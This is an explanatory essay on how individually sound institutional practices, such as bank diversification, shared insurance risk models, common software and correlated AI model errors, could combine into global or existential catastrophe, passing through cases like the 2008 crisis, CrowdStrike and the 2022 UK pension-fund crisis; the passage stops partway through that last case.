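# How Normal Institutional Practices Could Lead to Existential Catastrophe

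## What the argument claims

Existential-risk researchers study what could end human history early or permanently ruin its prospects. Most of their work deals with distinct hazards, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war, pandemics and AI systems with goals that diverge from human interests. A smaller group of writers worries that banks, regulators, ministries, companies and professional bodies might cause a disaster on that scale while each does what its own standards recommend. They argue that this could happen without malice, carelessness or a single decisive accident. Parts of this argument appear in existential-risk research, the economics of financial crises, the sociology of accidents and recent work on AI.

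A well-known statement of the argument's first half comes from finance. On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was coming. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question the following June. The two convenors, an economist and a historian, wrote up the discussion as a letter, which went to Buckingham Palace on 22 July 2009 (Besley and Hennessy 2009, *The Global Financial Crisis*).

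Besley and Hennessy told the Queen that "everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly on its own merit," and that by standard measures of success people were often doing it well. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee had helped keep inflation low and stable, as its mandate required. But the risk calculations mostly covered slices of financial activity, and they may have been right to show each risk as small even though the risk to the whole system was vast. No single authority had jurisdiction over the imbalances that connected these slices.

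### Existential and global catastrophe

The financial crisis was nowhere near an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts the possibilities into four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, by which he means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
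- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets that far, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His definition includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable dystopia. He excludes a new dark age, though it would be terrible, because he is concerned with permanent loss.

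A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which recovery remains possible. Wars and plagues have caused harm on that scale more than once, according to the publisher's summary of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*. United States law limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, according to the statutory text on GovInfo. That definition would exclude an unbreakable world dictatorship, and with it several of the more plausible outcomes in the argument about institutions.

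Permanence matters so much because it adds the loss of the future that could have followed. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. His reason was that civilised history so far may be a tiny fraction of what could follow. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for about 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

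That sum assumes that the value of lives adds up, no matter when people live. Bostrom adopts this assumption for simplicity, and it is open to dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on other theories of population ethics.

Greaves also raises two problems, one about knowledge and one about cause, that bear directly on institutions. First, if an AI-equipped dictatorship took over the world and looked permanent, an observer shortly afterwards still could not be certain that it was. Second, suppose that someone helps a stranger across the road and, through an unpredictable chain of events, a permanent tyranny follows a century later. It seems more natural to say that the help led to a catastrophe than that it was one. The same applies to a routine loan or audit.

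One of her candidate definitions copes well with both problems, because it compares two dates and does not have to pick out an event. An existential catastrophe has occurred between them if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − E₀)

Here E₁ is the expected value of humanity's future at the earlier date (the average over possible futures, weighted by their objective chances), E₂ is the same quantity at the later date, and E₀ is the expected value that would remain if humanity had gone painlessly extinct at the earlier date. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent is also reasonable. Decades of drift could meet this condition before anybody knew it. But to apply the condition, someone has to say which theory of the world the chances come from, and Greaves considers this a real difficulty.

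### How sound practice can add up to failure

Best practice is a way of working that the relevant profession or regulator recommends at the time. People judge it by its results for the actor who uses it. Systemic failure is the breakdown of a whole system rather than of one member. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accidents" for failures that arise from the structure of a complex system. Inferring that what is safe for each member is safe for all of them together is a fallacy of composition.

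For example, one person leaving a packed concert can sensibly head for the nearest visible exit. But when thousands do this at once and can see only one exit, they press against each other. Those at the back cannot see what is happening a few metres ahead, so they keep coming, and people fall.

Something close to this happened at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died and more than 500 were injured on 24 July 2010. Helbing and Mukerji (2012), in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, reconstructed the day from public videos and planning documents. Visitors entered and left through the same tunnel and ramp. According to an expert report they summarise, the only way out that people in the crush could see was a narrow staircase, and the pressure towards it grew. The festival ground was apparently not overcrowded. Helbing and Mukerji blame the interaction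 of several factors and stress that things can go terribly wrong even when no one has bad intentions.

Financial regulators had made the same mistaken inference when they assumed that rules which kept each bank safe would keep the system safe. Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) argue in *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* that in a crisis, the steps a bank takes to protect itself can undermine the system's stability. They conclude that regulation "must do more than instil best practice amongst bankers".

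### The premises

Stated in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Each practice is sound by its local standard.
2. Many actors follow it.
3. The standard leaves out the joint effect of everyone following it.
4. That joint effect can reach global scale.
5. The damage is permanent.
6. No one corrects the practice in time.

Premise 1 requires only that the practice meet its standard, which may be a poor one. The fallacy of composition is relevant to premise 3, because a supervisor who examines banks one at a time can do the job perfectly and never see the danger. Premises 5 and 6 are easy to confuse, but permanence concerns what people could still repair after the damage, whereas correction concerns what they do beforehand, while the practice is still spreading.

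All six premises have to be true of the same case. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all six would be about 26 per cent. A single very doubtful premise would therefore make a particular scenario unlikely. But the world contains many widely shared practices, and the conclusion requires only one of them to lead to existential catastrophe. The overall risk could be worth worrying about even if the odds for any given practice are low, although someone would still have to show that those odds are not negligible.

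The financial crisis gives some support to the first three premises on this list and part of the fourth, but none to the fifth. Governments intervened, and by the time of the letter the state owned most of the bank with the 4,000 risk managers.

### How strong a conclusion?

The claim that normal institutional practice is dangerous can mean different things. The most modest version is that normal practice makes other hazards worse. For example, a virus or a war does the damage, but ordinary decisions made years earlier have left society less able to cope. This version requires the first three premises and a hazard from another source.

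Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give an example from AI. Unemployment caused by automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda would not directly lead to catastrophe, but they could damage international cooperation so badly that states fail to deal with climate change or synthetic biology. The chapter divides risk into a hazard, a society's vulnerability to it and the society's exposure to it, so that people do not focus only on the hazard.

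A stronger conclusion is that normal practice can cause a global catastrophe without any outside hazard. This also requires premise 4, and enough of premise 6 for the harm to come before the correction. The financial crisis is the most obvious candidate, though a banking collapse followed by recession may not have been bad enough to count as a global catastrophe.

The boldest claim is that normal practice can cause an existential catastrophe. This claim holds only if all six premises are true. Liu and colleagues lean towards it. They hold that a sudden existential disaster is sufficient but not necessary for the worst outcome, and that slow or indirect routes may be more likely. The point about likelihood is a conjecture, and classifying vulnerabilities cannot show whether it is true.

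History can't settle it directly either, because nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe. This matters especially for institutions, since professional standards usually improve after something has gone wrong. Helbing and Mukerji note that authorities wrote and updated rules for mass events after the disasters at Bradford in 1985 and Hillsborough in 1989. Correcting standards after a catastrophe would be too late for existential risks, which Ord says "allow no second chances" and call for foresight instead of trial and error.

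### Followed, breached or disputed

Past disasters can still show whether the early premises are realistic, provided that one first asks whether the people involved followed accepted practice or breached it, or whether this is disputed.

Only failures that happen even though the rules were followed directly support the argument that normal practice can be the cause. Suppose a plant fails after its operator did every required inspection. Better enforcement of the same rules would not have prevented the failure, and it could make matters worse if the problem comes from everyone using one method. If the operator had skipped a required inspection that would have caught the fault, the case would instead show that breaking the rules is dangerous, and the remedy would be better enforcement.

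Whether a disaster resulted from accepted practice has to be judged by the standard in force at the time. There should be some evidence for that standard apart from the conduct itself, such as a written rule or a regulator's guidance. Otherwise "accepted practice" would mean whatever people did, and every disaster would count as a result of it. Inspectors find some broken rule after most accidents, but a violation disqualifies a case only if it contributed to the harm.

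The financial crisis, though a famous example, belongs under "disputed". Besley and Hennessy's sentence about everyone doing their job properly comes late in a letter that also mentions "wishful thinking combined with hubris", herding and a psychology of denial. They also report that the Bank for International Settlements had repeatedly expressed concern about mispriced risk, and that the Bank of England had issued many warnings. In a second letter, published in 2010 as *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*, they quoted the criticism that the Bank of England had cut back its financial stability wing and that the Treasury should have spotted the risks but failed to. If that criticism is right, some people were not doing their jobs properly.

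Progressive Economics' *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009), written a week after the first letter, rejected the explanation that there had been a failure of collective imagination. It blamed the economics profession for growing arrogant and narrow and making its members conform. This criticism supports the argument more than it weakens it, because an economist who conforms to the profession's dominant view is following accepted practice, however bad that practice is.

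Whether the Love Parade disaster involved a breach is also disputed, though the evidence leans towards one. Before the event there were concerns that the site would not meet standard safety requirements, and Helbing and Mukerji think it conceivable that officials did not weigh these concerns fully because they wanted to approve the festival. The city commissioned an expert opinion, but it dealt with evacuation and did not analyse normal entry and exit in detail.

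The later expert report found that fences had narrowed the ramp to 10.59 metres. At 82 people per metre per minute, that width allows a safe flow of about 52,000 people an hour, far below the 145,000 the organisers expected at the peak. Helbing and Mukerji answer that actual flows were 30 to 50 per cent below the forecast, that no significant queue formed at the narrow point before the authorities began controlling the flow there, and that the crush happened elsewhere on the site. The planners may well have fallen short of the standard without that shortfall causing the deaths.

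## When everyone adopts the same method

A common-cause failure happens when many units fail at once because they share a component, a method or an assumption. Engineers guard against it wherever they rely on backups, since two pumps that draw power from one cable are little better than a single pump. Institutions can end up in the same position without anyone planning it. One finds a method that beats the alternatives, and the others copy it. Regulators or insurers begin to require it because it has the best record, and people then stop maintaining the older methods. If the new method has an unnoticed flaw, every institution now has that flaw.

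In a hypothetical example, ten institutions each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. A tenth of those failures come from a cause that brings down all ten, so the chance of losing all of them together is 0.1 per cent a year. (Ten separate failures in the same year are too unlikely to matter.) Then they all adopt a better method, which halves each institution's chance of failure but makes every remaining failure a shared one. The chance of losing all ten rises to 0.5 per cent a year.

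| | Separate methods | One common method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given institution fails in a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of failures that hit all ten at once | one tenth | all |
| Expected number of failures in a year | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all ten fail together in a year | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The common method halves the expected number of failures but makes a joint failure five times as likely. Whether it is better overall depends on how much harm a joint failure does. If ten institutions failing at once does ten times as much harm as one failing, the common method is better. But if it does more than 2.25 times as much harm as ten separate failures, the institutions would have done better to keep their old methods.

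Experience would be a poor guide here. Over twenty years, the separate methods would produce about two failures, while the common method would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of producing none. Anyone comparing the records would recommend the common method, and so would a supervisor who examined any one institution.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

Diversification is a well-regarded practice in which banks spread their money over different assets so that one bad investment does not ruin them. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) proved that it lowers each bank's chance of failing but makes a systemic crisis more likely.

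*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (2020) restates the reasoning using only two banks and two assets whose returns are independent. A bank fails if its return falls below some level d. If each bank holds a different asset, both fail only when both assets return less than d. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, both banks earn the average of the two returns. They still both fail whenever both assets return less than d, because the average is then below d too. But they also both fail when one asset does badly enough to pull the average below d, even though the other returns d or more.

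Suppose that each asset's return is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and that a bank fails below 0.2. Specialised banks each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 4 per cent. Diversified banks each have an 8 per cent chance of failing, but because they hold the same portfolio they always fail together, so the chance of losing both doubles from 4 to 8 per cent. This happens even without panic or banks forcing down prices by selling at the same time, either of which could make matters worse.

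Wagner concludes that when a systemic crisis costs more than the individual failures added together, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best level of diversification may be arbitrarily low. In the example above, specialising is better than diversifying fully if a joint failure adds more than the cost of six single failures.

A financial system can tolerate isolated bank failures, but the total cost rises faster than the number of banks that fail at once. Regulators therefore have to choose between letting each bank make itself as safe as possible and requiring banks to differ, which would leave some of them less safe individually. The second policy would be awkward to defend after a bank failed, because the bank's owners could correctly point out that the regulator had kept them out of a safer portfolio.

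### One risk model for a whole industry

Insurers face a version of this problem in the catastrophe models they use to price cover against hurricanes or earthquakes. These computer models simulate how often such events happen and how much damage they do. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied existential risk, spent three years studying this problem with the insurer Amlin. Thirty academics and practitioners contributed to the resulting white paper, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015).

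*Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, describes how ordinary decisions push insurers towards the same few models. Building a good model is expensive, so insurers license one from a specialist vendor and have less reason to maintain in-house modelling skills. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a firm may calculate its minimum capital with an internal model if the regulator approves it. Regulators are likely to be more comfortable with a familiar model and may look hardest for errors in models that produce unexpected results. Managers also gain little by departing from their peers and are unlikely to be fired for choosing what others use.

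None of these people is behaving badly. The working party calls the result a conflict between good practice for individual firms and good practice for the health of the industry. But its evidence is largely the professional judgement of its members, many of whom came from catastrophe modelling in the London market. It also cites the ecologist Robert May and his colleagues, who found that banks' similar diversification strategies had worsened the 2008 crisis, but acknowledges that nobody had yet determined how far this applies to insurance.

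*A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) reports surveys by the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which supervises one of the main insurance centres. The share of responding firms that used only one vendor's model rose from 39.4 per cent in 2011 to 59.4 per cent in 2017, while the share using models from all three main vendors fell from 21.2 per cent to zero.

Heinrich and his co-authors then simulated an industry in which firms collect premiums, hold capital, buy reinsurance and sometimes go bankrupt. They compared versions of the industry with one, two, three and four risk models. The models were equally accurate on average, but each underestimated the danger in a different region. They ran each version 400 times and exposed all four to the same catastrophes.

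The total number of bankruptcy events was about the same whether firms used one model or four, but large events were more common with one. The runs with one model contained 4,212 events in which more than a tenth of firms failed, compared with 1,561 in the runs with four. About half as many risks went uninsured with four models. Reinsurance reduced the effect of using one model but did not remove it.

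Heinrich and colleagues assume in this comparison that different models have different blind spots, but real vendors fit their models to much of the same history. The working party cites a precedent from software, where engineers have had separate teams write the same program independently so that a majority vote could override any one team's mistake. The teams made similar errors in the same places. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much a few more vendors would help.

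This is a clear case of people following accepted practice, since European law required insurers to use certified models. But the mass bankruptcies happened only in a simulation, and even there, the largest events with a single model bankrupted a little over a third of the industry. The case supports the premises about sound practice, wide adoption and a neglected joint effect, but it provides little evidence about global harm.

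### Corn blight, CrowdStrike and the cloud

In 1970, the United States lost about 15 per cent of its corn crop, worth around a billion dollars at the time, to southern corn leaf blight. Roughly 85 per cent of American corn then carried a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stopped the plants from producing viable pollen. This saved growers of hybrid seed a great deal of labour, because they no longer had to remove the tassels (the male flowers) to keep the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. The trait also made corn highly susceptible to a new strain of the fungus that causes the blight.

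Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different names and different genes in the cell nucleus, but almost all of them shared a weakness in the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Counting varieties would therefore have made the crop look safer than it was.

This case belongs under "followed". Seed companies used the trait openly because it was cheaper and worked well, and farmers bought what the trade recommended. Ignoring a foreign warning did not breach the standard of the time, although the industry arguably should have known better, because scientists in the Philippines had linked the trait to blight in the early 1960s. Seed companies still had ordinary seed lines to return to, and yields recovered in 1971.

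CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and receives frequent updates so that it can recognise new attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Market share understated the danger because the organisations that an outage would harm most were also the most likely to buy the software.

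The customers followed accepted practice, since security advisers recommend this kind of software and prompt updating is standard advice. CrowdStrike's own conduct is disputed. A bug in its automatic check let the faulty file through, and the company sent the file to all customers at once, although software firms commonly release a change to a small group first. CrowdStrike did release new code in stages, but it treated these updates as data. Delta Air Lines sued for gross negligence, which CrowdStrike denied. If Delta is right, the case shows that one supplier's negligence can harm many careful customers. That is still a common-cause failure, but better enforcement at a single company could have prevented it.

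The cloud outages of late 2025 followed a similar pattern. Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, so thousands of unrelated organisations may depend on one company's equipment without knowing it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest of these companies, had a major outage on 20 October, and outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare followed within about a month. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) treats the AWS outage as a benchmark for failures in which a single breakdown in one layer cuts off critical services for many seemingly unrelated parties.

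These outages also belong under "disputed". Renting from a large provider is normal and often safer than running one's own servers. But cloud companies also advise customers to spread critical services over several regions, so a customer who kept everything in one region had not fully followed that advice. The three companies also failed on different days and for different reasons, so each outage was a common-cause failure among only one company's customers, and the existence of other companies limited the damage.

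Recovery in these cases took from hours to a growing season. People still had older seed, machines they could repair by hand, or a rival provider that was still working. None of these cases came close to a global catastrophe.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began a later literature that applies this reasoning to decisions made by algorithms. The word "monoculture" is borrowed from farming. In the paper's model, two firms hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is also available to its rival. The algorithm ranks applicants somewhat more accurately than a human does, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

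If both firms use the algorithm, they share one ranking, and whichever picks second has to take the next name on it. A separate human evaluator would give that firm a second opinion and give another chance to an applicant whom the algorithm had wrongly marked down. Each firm can still do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Part of what it gains, its rival loses, because a firm that chooses more accurately leaves a weaker pool behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for some levels of accuracy, both firms adopt the algorithm and both end up with worse hires on average than if they had kept their less accurate human evaluators, even though the algorithm works as intended.

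*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market where firms take shared advice. The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest instead of the best joint plan. The paper puts a limit on that loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in this market. This is a fair objection to alarm about hiring, but it concerns the total quality of the market's matches. The ten institutions above also did better on average after adopting a common method, but were in danger in the rare bad year.

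Whether AI systems would fail together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models, the systems behind chatbots. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, far more often than if they had guessed at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If that pattern holds, buyers who each pick the best model available will end up with many of the same mistakes, even when they buy from different suppliers.

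*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures what correlation does to a group. Ten copies of one model bet on the answers to 50 questions. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that such a group is worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0, ten forecasters count as ten; if ρ is 1, they count as one. The measured correlation was about 0.68, which makes the ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The figure ranged from about 1.2 for copies of a Mistral model to 1.6 for copies of a Llama model. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. So the test gives no good reason to think that the group did worse than one agent, only that nine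 extra copies did not help. An organisation that asks several copies of a model to check each other's work should not count them as several opinions.

Comparing models from different companies is a more important test. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the models may make similar errors because they have overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture. It also reports signs that some of the answers had leaked into the training data.

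These correlations look worse than they are, because some of the correlation comes from events being unpredictable and would appear among human experts too. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it did not.

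*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism. A claim that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they should agree. If two models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance on each question in the hard half. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time, but they now match on 76 per cent of questions, even though neither has influenced the other and they share no flaw. The choice of models and questions also affects whether they seem to agree too much.

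Whether a switch to AI adds to the risk of common-cause failure depends on what each institution would otherwise have used. The switch creates a shared weakness if a human underwriter or an older statistical model would have got right a question that the AI gets wrong, but uniformity does no added harm on a question that every available method gets wrong. None of these measurements compares AI with the alternatives across the institutions that now use language models, so they show that a common flaw is plausible but not how many decisions would depend on it.

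### When uniformity is worth its cost

Common methods benefit the firms that adopt them, and others too. They prevent many small failures, and once somebody finds a fault, people can fix it everywhere. Heinrich and colleagues accept that the quality control in Solvency II probably has substantial benefits. A hospital with an obscure operating system is less likely to fail when everyone else's systems do, but it may wait months for a security patch that others get overnight.

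The argument from quick fixes holds when a flaw appears in a few places first. Among the ten institutions, the common method's flaw might usually cause one to fail while the other nine still have time to correct it. If they did so in 80 per cent of cases, the chance of all ten failing would drop from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the same as under separate methods. Single failures would be much rarer, so the common method would be the better choice however bad a joint failure would be.

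CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after only 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Releasing updates in stages would have kept most of the benefit of common software, and the remaining customers could have waited once the first group's machines crashed.

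Using a variety of methods doesn't always help. A badly chosen alternative adds failures, and the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party warns that models that differ in many ways can still make the same wrong prediction about an extreme event. Forecasters often improve their results by averaging several models, and the working party recommends combining them. But if every insurer averages the same four models, they will all have the same forecast. That forecast will be better than any one model's, but when it is wrong, every insurer will be wrong at the same time, like Wagner's two diversified banks.

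Using a variety of models may also reduce accuracy less than people expect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews research showing that many tasks have many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, so institutions could in principle use different models without losing accuracy on average. Standard training methods often fail to produce this variety unless someone deliberately seeks it, and a single institution has little reason to do so because other institutions get most of the benefit.

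Uniformity is usually worth having when failures are small, appear in one place before another, and can be repaired without relying on the method that failed. It becomes less worthwhile as joint failure becomes more harmful. If losing all ten institutions would be an existential catastrophe, the small failures that uniformity prevents hardly matter compared with the chance of losing everything at once. Unless somebody can catch the flaw in time, a common method that turns every failure into a shared one would then have to be ten times as reliable as the separate methods in the example just to break even, and the method those ten institutions adopted was only twice as reliable.

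## When each actor's precaution endangers the rest

Sound practices can also combine badly. This is easiest to follow in finance, where balance sheets record every step. An institution under strain protects itself by selling assets, calling in loans or demanding more collateral from borrowers. Each of these steps makes conditions harder for other institutions, which then protect themselves in the same way and add to the strain on the first.

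### A bank that sells to stay safe

Suppose a bank owns assets worth 100. It borrowed 95 to buy them, and the remaining 5 is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses. Its regulator lets it hold assets worth up to 20 times its equity, so the bank is at the limit.

Prices then fall by 1 per cent. The assets are now worth 99, the debt is still 95 and equity is down to 4. A bank with equity of 4 may hold only 80 in assets, so it sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt. If no other bank is selling, the sale will hardly affect prices in a large market. The bank ends up safe and within the limit, with assets of 80 and equity of 4.

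But if every bank is in this position, they all sell at once and prices fall again, say by 1 per cent. The bank's assets fall from 80 to 79.2 and its equity drops to 3.2. It can now hold only 64 in assets, so it must sell a further 15.2.

Even without a legal limit, a careful manager would have reason to sell. The table shows the bank's equity after the first round of selling, assuming the bank sells before prices fall again.

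| | Other banks hold | Other banks sell |
|---|---|---|
| This bank sells 19 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| This bank holds | 4.00 | 3.01 |

A bank that sells never ends up with less equity than if it had held, and it ends up with more if the others sell. But all the banks are better off if they all hold than if they all sell.

At this limit, a bank has to sell 19 of assets for every 1 it loses. If each round of selling lowers prices by less than the fall that triggered it, the spiral dies out. Otherwise it continues until someone outside the group buys or the banks run out of equity. The bank could instead raise 0.95 of new equity for every 1 it loses and use it to repay debt, but investors are reluctant to supply capital during a crisis.

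### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin (2002) gave this kind of danger its name in *Endogenous Risk*. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that a system generates or amplifies, while exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the system. Endogenous risk appears when people's reactions to their environment also change it.

Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. It opened on 10 June 2000 and almost immediately swayed so violently that it had to close for more than 18 months. A person walking pushes slightly to the left and right about once a second. Among thousands of people walking at random, these pushes ought to cancel out. But once the bridge moved a little, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge,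 and ten more made it far worse. An LSE blog article on systemic risk points out that the bridge therefore seemed most stable just before the wobble began.

Danielsson and Shin argue that risk managers treat markets like roulette, where bets do not affect the outcome, although in a crisis markets are more like poker, where they do. Before the crash of October 1987, many American funds used portfolio insurance, which limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. This works for one fund in a large market, where it can find buyers. By 1987, however, formal programmes covered about $100 billion, or 3 per cent of the market. Prices fell by about 10 per cent in the three days before the weekend of the crash. The funds' formulas called for $12 billion of sales, but only about $4 billion had been completed. When trading opened on Monday 19 October, the funds still had the rest to sell, and buyers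 were scarce because so many funds were using the same technique.

In 1998, lenders' precautions spread losses among traders. Many traders had copied the strategies of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund. When some of them sold, prices moved against the rest. Their lenders then made margin calls, or demands for more collateral, and the traders sold more to meet them.

Danielsson and Shin say that under the right conditions such a collapse is "a near certainty". Their evidence can't support a probability that high, because they chose three episodes that all ended in turmoil and did not count the crowded markets that unwound quietly. They do show that a large crash can have a small cause. *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) later showed formally that ordinary shocks can produce extreme results when firms follow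 risk-sensitive rules and value their assets at current market prices.

Similar portfolios and models make this worse, so the mechanism overlaps with common-cause failure, but it can happen without them. Two banks with different portfolios and accurate models can still hurt each other if both have to sell into the same market.

### The Basel II warning

In early 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on international standards, proposed new rules called Basel II. The rules would let banks use their own risk models to help calculate how much capital they needed. Many of these models relied on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred.

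In May 2001, Daníelsson, Embrechts and five colleagues warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* that value-at-risk rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. Banks with similar models would adopt similar strategies at the start of a crisis and sell the same assets. The rules would also restrain the bolder investors who normally buy when others are selling, because falling prices would push them to their own risk limits. And since measured risk is low in a boom and high in a recession, banks would hold too little capital just before a crisis and lend too little after it.

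They still thought regulation was needed, because banks have no reason to count the harm their own sales do to others. They doubted that more disclosure would help, since publishing everyone's positions could make banks behave more alike. Part of their evidence for the crashes came from simulations by some of the same researchers, so in 2001 the warning was a well-argued possibility.

The crisis of 2007–9 confirmed the mechanism. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, describes how firms became more cautious as conditions worsened and cut their exposures. The cuts lowered prices and raised measured risk, which made other firms cut theirs too.

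Basel II is much harder to blame for the crisis. According to Wood's *Basel II backlash*, officials were calling for a review of the new rules before banks had fully implemented them. Banks already used value-at-risk models, partly under earlier Basel rules, so the researchers were right that such models were dangerous but not that this reform would cause the next crisis. A selling spiral also doesn't explain the bad loans or the wishful thinking that the British Academy letter described. The researchers wrote in their response that losses from operational mishaps do not spread from one institution to others, which is hard to reconcile with the later CrowdStrike outage.

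### The UK pension-fund crisis of 2022

Defined-benefit pension schemes promise their members a set income in retirement. When long-term interest rates fall, the present cost of those promises rises. Liability-driven investment (LDI) is a way to make a scheme's assets rise with that cost, mainly by holding long-dated gilts (British government bonds). Many schemes had a deficit and also wanted to own shares, which they hoped would grow faster. LDI funds therefore borrowed money to buy more gilts than the schemes' cash alone could buy.

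Investment consultants recommended LDI to pension scheme trustees, many of whom are not investment professionals. Schemes had used it for about 20 years, according to the law firm Stewarts' *House of Lords committee outlines recommendations for improving regulation of LDI*. Accounting standards also made LDI attractive. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *LDI House of Lords committee makes recommendations to government ministers*, employers had to compare a scheme's assets with the present value of the pensions it had promised, calculated at a low-risk interest rate. A fall in rates could therefore open a large gap in an employer's accounts unless the scheme's assets rose too.

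Cunliffe (2022), writing to Parliament as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that more than £1 trillion was in LDI strategies. In his simplified example, an LDI fund has borrowed half the value of its gilts, which then lose about 30 per cent of their value. If the gilts were worth 100, they are now worth 70 against a debt of 50, and the fund's cushion has shrunk from 50 to 20. To restore its original leverage, the fund must sell gilts worth 30 or obtain 15 in cash from the pension scheme. The scheme itself may be better off, because higher interest rates reduce the present cost of the pensions it has promised by more than its assets have lost, but it still has to find the cash quickly.

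On Friday 23 September 2022 the UK government announced a new growth plan, and the prices of gilts (UK government bonds) fell sharply. By Monday evening, managers of liability-driven investment (LDI) funds were telling the Bank of England that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a market that usually traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday evening several managers warned that funds were likely to owe more than their assets were worth and would have to start winding up the next morning. Banks that had lent to these funds would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral, pushing prices down further.

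The lenders' demand for collateral was a reasonable precaution. *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022), a Bank of England speech, calls the wider use of collateral an essential reform after the 2008 crisis, because it stops one firm's default from causing losses at many others. But it also means that many firms need cash at once when prices move suddenly. The worst trouble was in pooled funds, which served many small pension schemes and made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the LDI market. Their clients usually had a week or two to send money, but prices moved much faster.

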